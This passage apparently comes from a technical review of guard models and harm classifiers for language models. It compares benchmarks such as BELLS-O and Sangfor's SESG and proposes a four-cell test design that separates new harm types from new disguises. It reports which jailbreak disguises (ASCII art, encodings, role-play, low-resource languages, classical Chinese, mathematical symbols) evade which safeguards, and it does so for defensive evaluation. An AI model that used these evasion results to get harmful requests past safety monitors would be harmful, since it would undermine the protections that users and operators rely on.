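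Mariaccia and colleagues concluded from the overall results that a model recognises harm well because of its general capability. They call this the bitter lesson of misuse detection. Even NeMo, the best of the specialised products, was a version of GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. However, all the generalist models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and the follow-up benchmark reached a different conclusion.

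### BELLS-O: the same requests, plain and disguised

BELLS-O, by Waibl and colleagues, has 1,400 plain prompts, with 100 for each of 11 harm types and 300 harmless ones. The researchers took 720 of these as base requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, and disguised them with 13 techniques. Five place the request in a psychologically persuasive scenario. Because a language model has to write each scenario, every base request gets only one of these five. Each request therefore has at most nine disguised versions, and there are 6,406 in total.

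On the plain prompts, the best specialised system, Qwen3Guard's eight-billion-parameter version, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts, and the best generalist, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%. On disguised harmless prompts, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised systems and 14.2% for generalists. These figures suggest but don't establish that specialised systems recognise harmful content as well as generalists do but can't cope with unfamiliar forms.

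But the specialised systems in the two comparisons are mostly different products. Waibl and colleagues ran each one only on its main task, so guard models such as Qwen3Guard classified the plain prompts and five jailbreak detectors classified the disguised ones. These results don't show how Qwen3Guard would do on the disguised prompts.

The 50.4% also depends on the choice of harmless text. It is a median of averages over three datasets, one of which is a single harmless sentence wrapped in hundreds of ways. The two Prompt Guard models flagged about half of those wrapped versions, but only about 12% of the disguised harmless requests in the researchers' own set. They also caught fewer than a fifth of the harmful requests in that set.

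Only ten of the 33 systems ran on both plain and disguised prompts. The table shows their detection and false-positive rates, in per cent, on the plain prompts and on the researchers' own disguised set.

| System | Detection, plain | Detection, disguised | False positives, plain | False positives, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 40.7 |
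| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1 | 84.5 | 0.9 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4 | 65.4 | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6 | 85.7 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 | 84.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.9 | 70.0 | 0.2 | 6.1 |

Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.2 detect almost the same share of harmful prompts when the prompts are plain, but disguises lower Mistral Large 3's detection rate by 25 points and GPT-5.2's by only five. Across the systems, the rank correlation between detection rates on plain and disguised prompts is about 0.3. The ranking by false-positive rate changes less, with a correlation of about 0.7, but the rate on plain prompts doesn't predict how many false positives disguises will cause. Ministral 3B flagged 1.7% of plain harmless prompts and 40.7%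 of disguised ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none of the plain ones and 16.9% of the disguised ones.

These comparisons are rough because they include only ten systems and the disguised set covers only part of the plain one. The Claude models' low detection on plain prompts is partly due to the one-line instruction that every generalist received. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten points but lowered GPT-5.2's.

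BELLS-O also does not directly measure content shift. Its plain prompts test whether a system recognises harmful content at all, and any of the 11 harm types may have been in a system's training data.

### Results for individual disguises

Results on the 6,406 disguised prompts differ greatly by technique, even for a single system. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, in per cent. PIGuard is one of the dedicated detectors.

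| Disguise | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings | 93.9 / 0.0 | 97.9 / 81.0 | 79.5 / 79.0 |
| Languages with little training data | 88.8 / 1.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 | 16.6 / 8.1 |
| Structured data formats | 96.5 / 48.0 | 88.5 / 27.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| ASCII art | 11.6 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 33.3 | 90.0 / 88.0 |
| Psychological scenarios | 95.0 / 19.0 | 67.4 / 9.6 | 91.3 / 94.0 |
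| Request among harmless questions | 92.9 / 1.0 | 82.1 / 0.0 | 6.5 / 5.0 |

PIGuard's two rates are close together in every row, so it seems to respond to the disguise and hardly at all to the request. It was built to detect prompt injections, and on two collections of them it caught 92.1% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no generalist caught more than 69.2%. The generalists were at a disadvantage there because they were asked to detect harm, and many of the injections weren't harmful in themselves.

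GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected encoded harmful requests at similar rates, but GPT-5.2 flagged none of the encoded harmless requests, while Sonnet 4.6 flagged 81%. Some of Sonnet 4.6's false positives probably come from a separate safety filter that Anthropic runs on its service, because Waibl and colleagues count a block by that filter as a "harmful" verdict. Excluding those blocks lowers Sonnet 4.6's average false-positive rate on disguised prompts from 14.4% to 3.5%.

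Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful prompts written in ASCII art, which draws letters as patterns of keyboard characters. The two exceptions were PIGuard and LLM Guard, and LLM Guard flagged every ASCII-art prompt, harmful or not. The median detection rate was 10.1% for generalists and 43.1% for the dedicated detectors. Lakera Guard, the detector at that 43.1% median, also flagged 44% of the harmless ASCII art, so it wasn't distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones either.

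GPT-5.2 errs in opposite directions depending on the disguise. It missed most harmful requests in ASCII art and flagged no harmless ones, but it flagged almost half of the harmless requests in structured data formats. An average over all disguises hides this difference. If a system's results on one disguise predict its results on another so poorly, they are unlikely to predict much about how it handles an unfamiliar type of harm.

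### Does general capability decide?

The new results weaken the claim in BELLS. On plain prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) caught 92.7% of harmful requests, more than GPT-5.2. Among generalist models, Ministral 3B caught 92.9%, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74.0%.

Waibl and colleagues tested six pairs of models on disguised prompts, each pair from the same family with one model newer or larger than the other. The more capable model had fewer false positives in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer harmful requests. For example, averaged over all the jailbreak datasets, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 12.5%, compared with 90.5% and 15.9% for GPT-5.2. In the sixth pair, gpt-oss-120b caught far more harmful requests than gpt-oss-20b (88.2% against 67.3%) but also had more false positives.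 Capability seems to help mainly by reducing false positives on harmless requests in strange forms.

Results changed from BELLS to BELLS-O partly because the two compared generalists with different systems. On plain harmful questions, BELLS compared them with products that included jailbreak detectors, which were bound to do worse, while BELLS-O compared them with guard models trained for that task. General capability still matters for disguised prompts, where the best generalists have high detection rates and far fewer false alarms than the dedicated detectors.

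### Three new forms and three new harms

Ming and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison of form shift and content shift. Sangfor put a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters into service on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 examples. Over the next three months, customers' traffic and the company's security team turned up 15 threats that it handled badly. The study follows six of them:

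- **New in form:** rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play framing, and rewriting in mathematical symbols.
- **New in content:** false claims about which country a territory belongs to, misinformation that could lead to physical harm, and help with gambling.

The test sets come mostly from real traffic and contain both harmful and harmless inputs. For gambling and role-play, the paper gives the starting model's detection and false-positive rates as well as its F1 (all out of 100):

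| | Gambling (new content) | Role-play (new form) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 42.58 | 97.38 |
| False-positive rate | 17.79 | 66.87 |
| F1 | 52.42 | 84.12 |

The guard model was about equally poor at telling harmful from harmless inputs on gambling and role-play, although its F1 was much higher on role-play. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, it would have labelled 62% of the gambling inputs and 65% of the role-play inputs correctly. Most of its errors on gambling would have been misses, while nearly all of its errors on role-play would have been false alarms.

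F1 hides the difference because it ignores harmless inputs that the classifier correctly passes, and because it depends on the share of harmful inputs in the test. The three role-play figures are consistent only if about 66% of that test set is harmful. A classifier that flagged everything would then have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be

F1 = 2 × 0.66 × 1 / (0.66 + 1) ≈ 0.80

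The guard model's 84 is barely better than that. By the same calculation, about 47% of the gambling set is harmful, so flagging everything would score 64, higher than the guard model's 52.

The kind of shift doesn't reliably predict whether a classifier will miss harmful inputs or raise false alarms, so the direction of error has to be measured separately for each threat. New content caused misses in the gambling test and a new form caused false alarms in the role-play test. That may be because a gambling question reads like ordinary text, while an elaborate role-play resembles the jailbreaks in a guard model's training data. But these are only one threat of each kind, and other results don't fit the pattern as well. On mathematical symbols, also a new form, the starting model's F1 was 58. If it had flagged nearly all the harmful inputs, its F1 could be that low only if harmful inputs made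 up less than about 41% of the test, so it probably missed many of them. GPT-5.2 also missed harmful inputs written as ASCII art, another new form.

### Other guard models on the same threats

Ming and colleagues also ran eight public guard models on the six threats. This tested the same models on both unfamiliar forms and unfamiliar content, a comparison that BELLS-O lacks. The figures below are F1 scores, with one average for the three new forms and another for two of the new harms. The territorial claims are reported separately.

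| Guard model | Three new forms | Gambling and physical-harm misinformation | Territorial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8 | 59.3 | 21.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.6 | 86.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 80.2 | 46.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 77.6 | 42.2 | 27.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 69.5 | 68.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.0 | 47.7 | 0.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39.8 | 36.2 | 0.1 |
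| ShieldGemma 2B | 25.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

Scores in the territorial column probably reflect policy more than robustness. Sangfor's harm types follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where its customers operate. The other guard models ran with their own standard prompts, which presumably didn't include those rules. One test question is about hot pot, with a claim about a territory slipped in. A model whose policy doesn't cover such claims is right to pass it, so counting this as a failure confuses content shift with a change of policy. Gambling may raise a milder version of the same problem, since it is legal in many places.

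Leaving out the territorial claims, the rank correlation between the other two columns is about 0.7 across all eight models, mostly because Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are low in both. Among the remaining five models, it falls to 0.2. Ming and colleagues point out that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were designed around English and cope poorly with the mixture of Chinese and English in the tests. A language problem would lower both scores even if the two kinds of shift were unrelated.

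For example, the two largest of those five, Qwen3Guard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B, are almost equal on the new forms but 27 points apart on the new harms. A buyer who tested them only on the new forms would have no reason to prefer either one. Some of the form scores may be inflated, since a model that flagged every role-play prompt would score about 80, and the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 80.5. But the two 8B models are within about five points of each other on each of the three forms.

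It is unclear how new these threats were to the public guard models. Their developers may have trained them on role-play or gambling, in which case the table compares performance on different subjects and styles without measuring a shift. The threats were unfamiliar to Sangfor's model, but the researchers chose them for that reason. This excluded any disguise or harm type that the model already handled well, so the model's six low starting scores can't show how often either kind of shift hurts performance.

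The researchers also have a stake in the outcome, since some work at Sangfor and the lead author did the research during an internship there. They say the deployed model missed all six threats. That description fits gambling, but the starting model caught 97% of harmful role-play, and its problem there was false alarms.

### Using an anomaly detector to find new threats

A guard model can be updated only after a person or a system notices a problem. AdaptiveGuard, a system from 2025, tries to automate the detection. According to Ming and colleagues, it treats jailbreaks as anomalies, meaning inputs that look unlike its training data, and fine-tunes the guard model on the ones it detects.

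The researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats. All three new forms triggered its detector, but the territorial claims and the physical-harm misinformation did not, so the guard model never learned either of them. Its F1 stayed at 18.8 on the territorial claims and 70.1 on the misinformation, but reached between 86 and 95 on the four threats that triggered the detector. Even for those four, the detector marked only 20 to 60% of the examples, but the researchers gave AdaptiveGuard the whole batch so that it had the best chance of learning.

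Ming and colleagues say the detector didn't flag the misinformation because harmful content in ordinary wording doesn't look anomalous. That is plausible for a question about hot pot, but the detector did flag gambling, which they also describe as ordinary in form. Perhaps the names of games and talk of odds were rare in AdaptiveGuard's training data, while the misinformation used everyday words. Whether an anomaly detector flags a new harm may depend on how distinctive that harm's vocabulary is.

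A guard model that relies on such a trigger would keep getting better at detecting threats that look strange, but would still miss the ones that don't. Its results on new disguises would then predict its results on new harms even less well. For this reason, Sangfor searches for novel conversations by meaning, but it still learns of most new harm types from customers.

### Does fixing one weakness help with the other?

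Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), Sangfor's system for updating its guard model, generates different training data for the two kinds of threat. For a new disguise, a language model works out the rewriting rules from at least 30 examples. The plain requests to be rewritten come from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests are ordinary, and 20 to 30% are borderline.

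A new harm type has no existing set of labelled plain requests to rewrite, so language models imitate at least 30 real examples, guided by a description of the harm, and vary the subject within it, for instance from poker to baccarat. The harmless examples here are all near misses, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. With either method, a round produces about 4,000 examples.

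SESG then keeps every example that the current guard model gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. The hard examples are mostly harmful for gambling and mostly harmless for role-play. Training on them alone could make the model overcorrect, so SESG adds more easy examples from the class that the model already handles well. When the researchers favored easy examples from the other class on gambling, the false-positive rate after training was 8.0% instead of 1.5%. The same change made little difference on role-play, where detection fell from 97.7% to 95.3% and the false-positive rate improved slightly. The evidence for choosing easy examples according to the direction of the model's errors therefore comes mainly from gambling.

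The six rounds also test whether learning one threat helps with the next. Ming and colleagues added the threats one at a time, retraining the model on all the data so far, and measured F1 on every threat after each round. The rows are in training order.

| Threat | Starting model | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (form) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
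| Territorial claims (content) | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physical-harm misinformation (content) | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling (content) | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play (form) | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols (form) | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised the scores by 3 to 11 points, and training on the threat itself added 11 to 74. There is no sign that training on one threat helps more with others of the same kind. Training on classical Chinese did not improve the score on mathematical symbols, although both are new forms, but it raised the score on physical-harm misinformation by ten points. Training on the territorial claims didn't help with physical-harm misinformation, although both are misinformation. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the paper reports only one sequence of training runs, in one order.

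None of this showed in scores on ordinary benchmarks. The starting model had an F1 of 86.3 on Aegis and 93.7 on S-Eval, a Chinese safety benchmark. After learning all six threats, the model scored 88.5 and 94.7.

The improvements on new forms have some independent support. The researchers recreated a published attack for each of the three disguises and kept these attacks out of training. The final model's F1 on them was between 92 and 97. The researchers had no public test sets for the three new harms, so those results come only from Sangfor's own traffic. SESG also failed on one of the 15 threats, a new form that uses languages with little training data. It stopped after two attempts because the language models that write its training examples are also weak in those languages.

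## How should test data be split to tell the two apart?

To separate content shift from form shift, a test has to change one and keep the other fixed. A random split changes neither, and a test on someone else's dataset usually changes both, along with the length and origin of the texts. A tester can instead choose which harm types and transformations to include in training, then test every combination of harm type and transformation.

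### Random splits

A random split puts the same harm types, transformations and sources into both training and test data, so a high score may not even show that a classifier recognises harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven open models, each time using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a random 20% of the same data. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored 84% to 100% on the same kind of split, usually above 95%, so evidently little more than vocabulary is needed to tell the two collections apart.

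Fomin's benchmark has the same weakness on a larger scale. Six of its datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as the Enron emails. A classifier that recognises the style of those emails can label them correctly without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This doesn't prove that the harm classifier relied on the same shortcut, and removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC. But a random split cannot rule the shortcut out, because the shortcut works equally well on the training and test data.

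### Testing on another dataset

The obvious remedy is to test on a dataset not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained probes on a harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on another harmless dataset, Dolly, and two other harmful ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for three of the seven models.

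| Model | Harmful training data | Random split | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
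| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The best detection rate for any model on either harmful set was 43.4%, and the worst was zero. Both the types of harm and the phrasing differed from the training data, so this design can't separate their contributions to the drop. Alpaca consists of instructions, while the harmful training prompts were mostly questions. Many AdvBench requests are instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat instructions as harmless would pass them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly includes plenty of questions and the probes passed most of them.

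Wang and colleagues ran two controls that come closer to an answer. For the first, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that a request about making a weapon became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts correctly passed only 8 to 37% of these cleaned versions. For the second, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing what they asked. The probes then passed 83 to 100% of them. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, again as percentages labelled correctly:

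| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | 99.5 | – |
| **Harmless content** | 20.6 | 96.0 |

The two sets of harmless prompts differ only in phrasing, so the 75-point gap between their results is good evidence that the probe relied on how AdvBench prompts are worded. However, an OpenAI model also wrote Alpaca, the harmless training set, so GPT-4o's rephrasing may have moved the prompts closer to Alpaca's style in particular.

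Neither control covers harmful requests in the new phrasing, so that cell remains empty. An operator would care most about this case, because it would show whether the probe misses a familiar harm when the wording changes. The poor results on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that the probe would miss it, but the harm types may also have changed in those datasets.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is a more systematic version of the same idea. Fomin trained a probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every dataset had been left out once. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under repeated random splits and 0.912 with datasets left out. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. For the models other than Llama, Fomin picked the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, so their true drop may be slightly larger.

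Leaving out a whole dataset estimates how a classifier will do on data from a new source far better than a random split does, but it doesn't identify the kind of shift. When Fomin left out each of the two datasets of plain harmful requests in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The lower rate on HarmBench might be due to less familiar harms or to the extra context that accompanies some of its requests. The result also depends on which datasets stay in training, since one similar to the omitted dataset makes the test easier, as it did for these two.

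### Steps of a four-cell test

A four-cell test controls what each cell contains instead of accepting whatever mixture a dataset brings. It takes seven steps:

1. **Fix the policy.** Write down one version and label everything under it, so that no rule changes between training and test. If the classifier reads its policy, decide whether that text will describe the unseen harm types.
2. **Collect base requests in plain language and label each with its harm type.** For every harmful request, add a harmless one on the same subject.
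3. **Divide the harm types into seen and unseen.** Keep all requests about the unseen types out of training, including the harmless ones.
4. **Group the transformations into families, and hold out whole families.** Plain writing always counts as seen.
5. **Divide the base requests into training, validation and test sets before transforming any of them.** A harmful request and its harmless partner go into the same set.
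6. **Apply the transformations to harmful and harmless requests alike.** The training and validation sets get only the seen families, while the test set gets all of them.
7. **Choose the threshold on the validation set, then leave it alone.** The validation set contains only seen harm types and seen families.

Step 3 removes the harmless requests too, because leaving them in could mislead the classifier. If the training data contained questions about caring for parrots but none about selling them, the classifier could learn to treat any mention of parrots as a sign that a request is harmless. It would then do worse on parrot sales than a classifier trained on no requests about parrots.

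The order of step 5 matters because a request and its disguised versions are closely related. Suppose that each request has five versions and the tester shuffles all the texts, then puts a quarter of them in the test set. For any test text, the chance that the other four versions are also in the test set is about 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. The other 99.6% of test texts would have at least one version in the training data, so a classifier could recognise many test requests because it had trained on other versions of them.

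### A small worked design

For example, a policy might forbid six things: fraud, harassment, burglary, privacy violations, copyright violations and trade in protected animals. For each one, the tester collects 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless partners, 2,400 requests in all. The tester then splits each group of 200 into 120 for training, 30 for validation and 50 for testing.

There are five ways of writing a request: plain English, letter-substitution ciphers, translation, role-play framing and structured data formats. For the first run, the tester treats copyright and animal trade as the unseen harm types, and role-play and structured data as the unseen ways of writing a request.

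The classifier trains on four harm types in three forms. That gives 4 × 120 × 3 = 1,440 harmful texts and as many harmless ones. Validation uses 4 × 30 × 3 = 360 of each. The test set has these counts:

| | Plain, cipher, translation (seen) | Role-play, structured data (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| **Four seen harm types** | 600 harmful, 600 harmless | 400 harmful, 400 harmless |
| **Two unseen harm types** | 300 harmful, 300 harmless | 200 harmful, 200 harmless |

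The two cells in the top row use the same 200 harmful requests, and the two in the bottom row use another 100, so moving across a row changes only the form. Moving down a column changes the harm types but keeps the mixture of forms the same. Several texts come from each request, which makes the results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent texts.

Moving down a column also changes the set of requests, and the new set may simply be harder. The tester can therefore repeat the experiment with a different pair of harm types held out each time, until every type has been unseen. This takes three runs, or six if the tester repeats them with the other two disguise families held out.

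Each harm type is then unseen in two runs and seen in four, always with the same 50 harmful test requests. The difference between its detection rate when seen and when unseen is close to the drop in detection defined earlier for leaving a harm type out, but not identical, because the runs that include the type leave out a different pair. The same comparison works for each family of disguises.

Training a simple probe six times is quick, since Fomin reports that one run takes minutes once the activations are available. Fine-tuning a large guard model six times takes much more compute. A tester who has compute for only two runs could train one classifier on everything and another on everything except the held-out types and families.

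### Overlaps and near-duplicates

Harm types overlap. For example, a request for help forging a permit to sell a parrot involves both fraud and animal trade. Suppose animal trade is the unseen type. If the request is in the training data under "fraud", the classifier has already seen an example of animal trade. If it is in the test data under "animal trade", the classifier can flag it for the fraud alone. The simplest solution is to give each request every label that applies and exclude requests that mix seen and unseen types. The tester should also search the training data for unlabelled examples of the unseen types.

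If the unseen harm types closely resemble trained ones, the test is easier but still valid. Researchers should report which trained type is closest to each unseen type.

Requests can also be near-copies of each other. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, assembled four sets totalling 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on matching topics. One source collection of 163 pairs shared 12 exact pairs with an earlier version of another set, and Schwarz removed them before combining the two for one experiment. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of the prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, though all of these were harmless.

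A search for exact copies misses rewordings. Two people who each write 100 requests about selling protected parrots will probably produce many that differ by only a few words. Testers can group requests with similar meanings and assign each whole group to training, validation or testing.

### When is a transformation really new?

A familiar kind of cipher with a new alphabet, such as one held out in the CIFR benchmark, tests whether a classifier adapts to a new key, not a new method. A practical rule is to put two transformations in the same family if the same procedure reverses both, given the right key for each.

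Broad labels can also hide differences. In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues grouped Base64, ROT13 and the replacement of letters with similar-looking digits as "encoding". The rule above would put Base64 and ROT13 in different families. The researchers also applied only one of these encodings to each base request, in rotation, so a comparison between Base64 and ROT13 uses different requests.

Some prompts combine a seen transformation with an unseen one. If translation is seen and role-play is unseen, for example, a translated role-play prompt is partly familiar. Such prompts are best left out of the four cells and tested separately.

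Some transformations work only for some types of harm. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their disguised prompts because most of their hate speech examples are statements, and the disguises only work on requests. Their plain set therefore covers 11 harm types and their disguised set covers 10. Comparing the two sets directly would mix the effect of the disguises with the effect of removing hate speech. Comparing only the base requests that appear in both sets avoids this.

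The same goes for requests that a transformation damages. If 10% of the translations fail a quality check and the tester deletes only those texts, the translated set no longer matches the plain one, and the missing requests may well be the longest or most technical. Deleting all versions of those requests keeps the cells comparable but makes the test smaller and perhaps easier.

Quality checks can also distort a test. For one test set, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as stories. To make sure the stories still asked for something harmful, they automatically checked whether the model's response was harmful. This helps keep the labels correct, but it favours stories that drew a harmful response, so the set partly measures how well a classifier detects successful attacks.

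### Harmless partners and fixed thresholds

Schwarz's experiment shows why the harmless requests should be on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Schwarz fitted a simple probe to each of five models, using 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests. Schwarz then used another 100 of each to choose the layer and to set the threshold so that it caught about 95% of harmful requests. The probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on further AdvBench requests and harmless prompts from XSTest.

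Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 matched pairs of requests, each with one request for harmful help and one for legitimate help on the same topic. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. Judged by detection rates alone, the probes would have seemed to transfer almost perfectly.

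XSTest did not reveal this problem, although it consists of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. Schwarz's probes flagged few of them, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80%. A low false-positive rate on one set of difficult harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

Keeping the threshold fixed also makes it possible to check whether the threshold or the scores caused the errors. Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, keeping the two requests of each pair together. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, so the old thresholds were not the only problem. The scores of harmful and harmless requests also overlapped too much.

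If the tester had chosen the threshold on the test data from the start, they could not have separated these two problems. Other choices, such as the layer a probe reads or the wording of a generalist's instructions, should also be made without the test data. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They note that the probe that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. Reporting that probe instead would have made the probes look too robust, because no one could have known to choose it without the test data.

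### One harm type, several forms

The Gemini probe study is a good example of a test that isolates form. Kramár and colleagues studied only requests for help with cyberattacks, so the harm type stayed the same. They listed which kinds of data they used for training, validation and testing, and no prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. The table shows their five kinds of attack data and the percentage of attacks missed by two versions of an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. One version was trained on short prompts and conversations, and the other was also trained on long prompts.

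| Attack data | In training | In validation | Missed, standard training (%) | Missed, long prompts added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | Yes | Yes | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Multi-turn conversations | Yes | No | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| Long prompts | No | No | 87.9 | 1.3 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | No | No | 43.4 | 35.5 |

"In training" refers to the standard version. That version missed over a third of the attacks in conversations, which it had trained on, but very few of the known jailbreaks, which it hadn't. Comparing seen and unseen forms within a single run can therefore mislead, because an unfamiliar form isn't necessarily a hard one. The two results for long prompts are a much better measure because they use the same type of probe and the same test prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%,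 while the false-positive rate on ordinary long prompts rose only from 0.0% to 1.2%.

Changing the probe's design also worked. The probe the researchers selected for further experiments missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, even though it hadn't trained on any long prompts, because it scores short stretches of text separately and uses the highest score. They chose this design partly because of its test results, so those results may slightly overstate its performance.

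Kramár and colleagues applied the known jailbreaks to harmful requests from the test set but not to harmless ones, a gap that step 6 would have closed. As with CIFR's ciphers, the probe may therefore have a low miss rate simply because it flags anything in that form. For long prompts, they did build a harmless set by a similar method.

They also deliberately made the validation data differ from the test data. The ordinary harmless prompts in training came from one Google product, and those in validation and testing came from another. Validation used only prompts unrelated to coding, while testing used only coding prompts. This prevents the threshold from being tuned to the kind of traffic in the test. But if false positives had gone up, nobody could have told whether the new product or the new subject was the cause.

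### Test prompts that the classifier may have seen

For the four-cell test, the tester must control the training data. With a finished guard model, a tester has to rely on new prompts, like the 145 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. In that study, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

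These accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guard model that rarely flags anything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is lower on the new set even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts. The approximate detection rates below are estimated for each set from the study's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts, and their ranges allow for any result on the ten new harmless prompts.

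| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Detection rate, public (%) | Detection rate, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy dropped by 26 points, but its detection rate hardly changed, so its apparent failure to generalise comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. The same is true of Granite Guardian's smaller drop, but Qwen3Guard's detection rate collapsed.

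This doesn't show that Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts, because the new prompts also differ in form. Of the 145, 28 present a request as corporate business and 47 as research, and they avoid openly harmful words. The study acknowledges that its prompts may favour styles its author expected to work, and that it can't prove contamination, meaning that the training data included test material.

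Two more sets of prompts would help separate the explanations. The first would put the public requests in the same business and research settings. If Qwen3Guard missed these too, the settings would be at least part of the problem. The second would be new requests covering the same harm types as the public ones and written in the same plain style. If Qwen3Guard caught far fewer of these than of the public requests, contamination would become the more likely explanation.

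A developer who controls the fine-tuning data usually still can't hold anything out of the underlying language model's earlier training data. The developer can estimate the influence of that earlier data by giving the underlying model the policy and testing it on the same four cells before any fine-tuning. If the underlying model already catches most requests about selling protected parrots, the guard model's success on those requests is little evidence of what it learned from fraud and harassment examples.

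For a classifier that reads its policy, the tester can also invent a rule, such as a ban on selling blue teapots. Such sales are unlikely to be labeled harmful in any training data, so a classifier that starts flagging them when the policy forbids them must be applying the written rule.

### Test prompts written by a related model

Newly written prompts can still be familiar to a classifier if a language model wrote them. In the first run of BELLS-O, a model related to the Mistral classifier had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased those 380, the classifier's detection rate across all 1,100 fell by three percentage points, or roughly 33 prompts. If all of those were among the 380, the detection rate on the paraphrased prompts fell by about nine points.

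Paraphrasing could have replaced one model's traces with another's, so the researchers used a model that wasn't among the classifiers in the benchmark and trained it to turn Mistral-style text back into human-style text. The synthetic prompts were slightly easier than the rest for 20 of 24 classifiers, by a median of 2.8 points. But Mistral's own models didn't benefit more than the others, so the paraphrasing seems to have worked.

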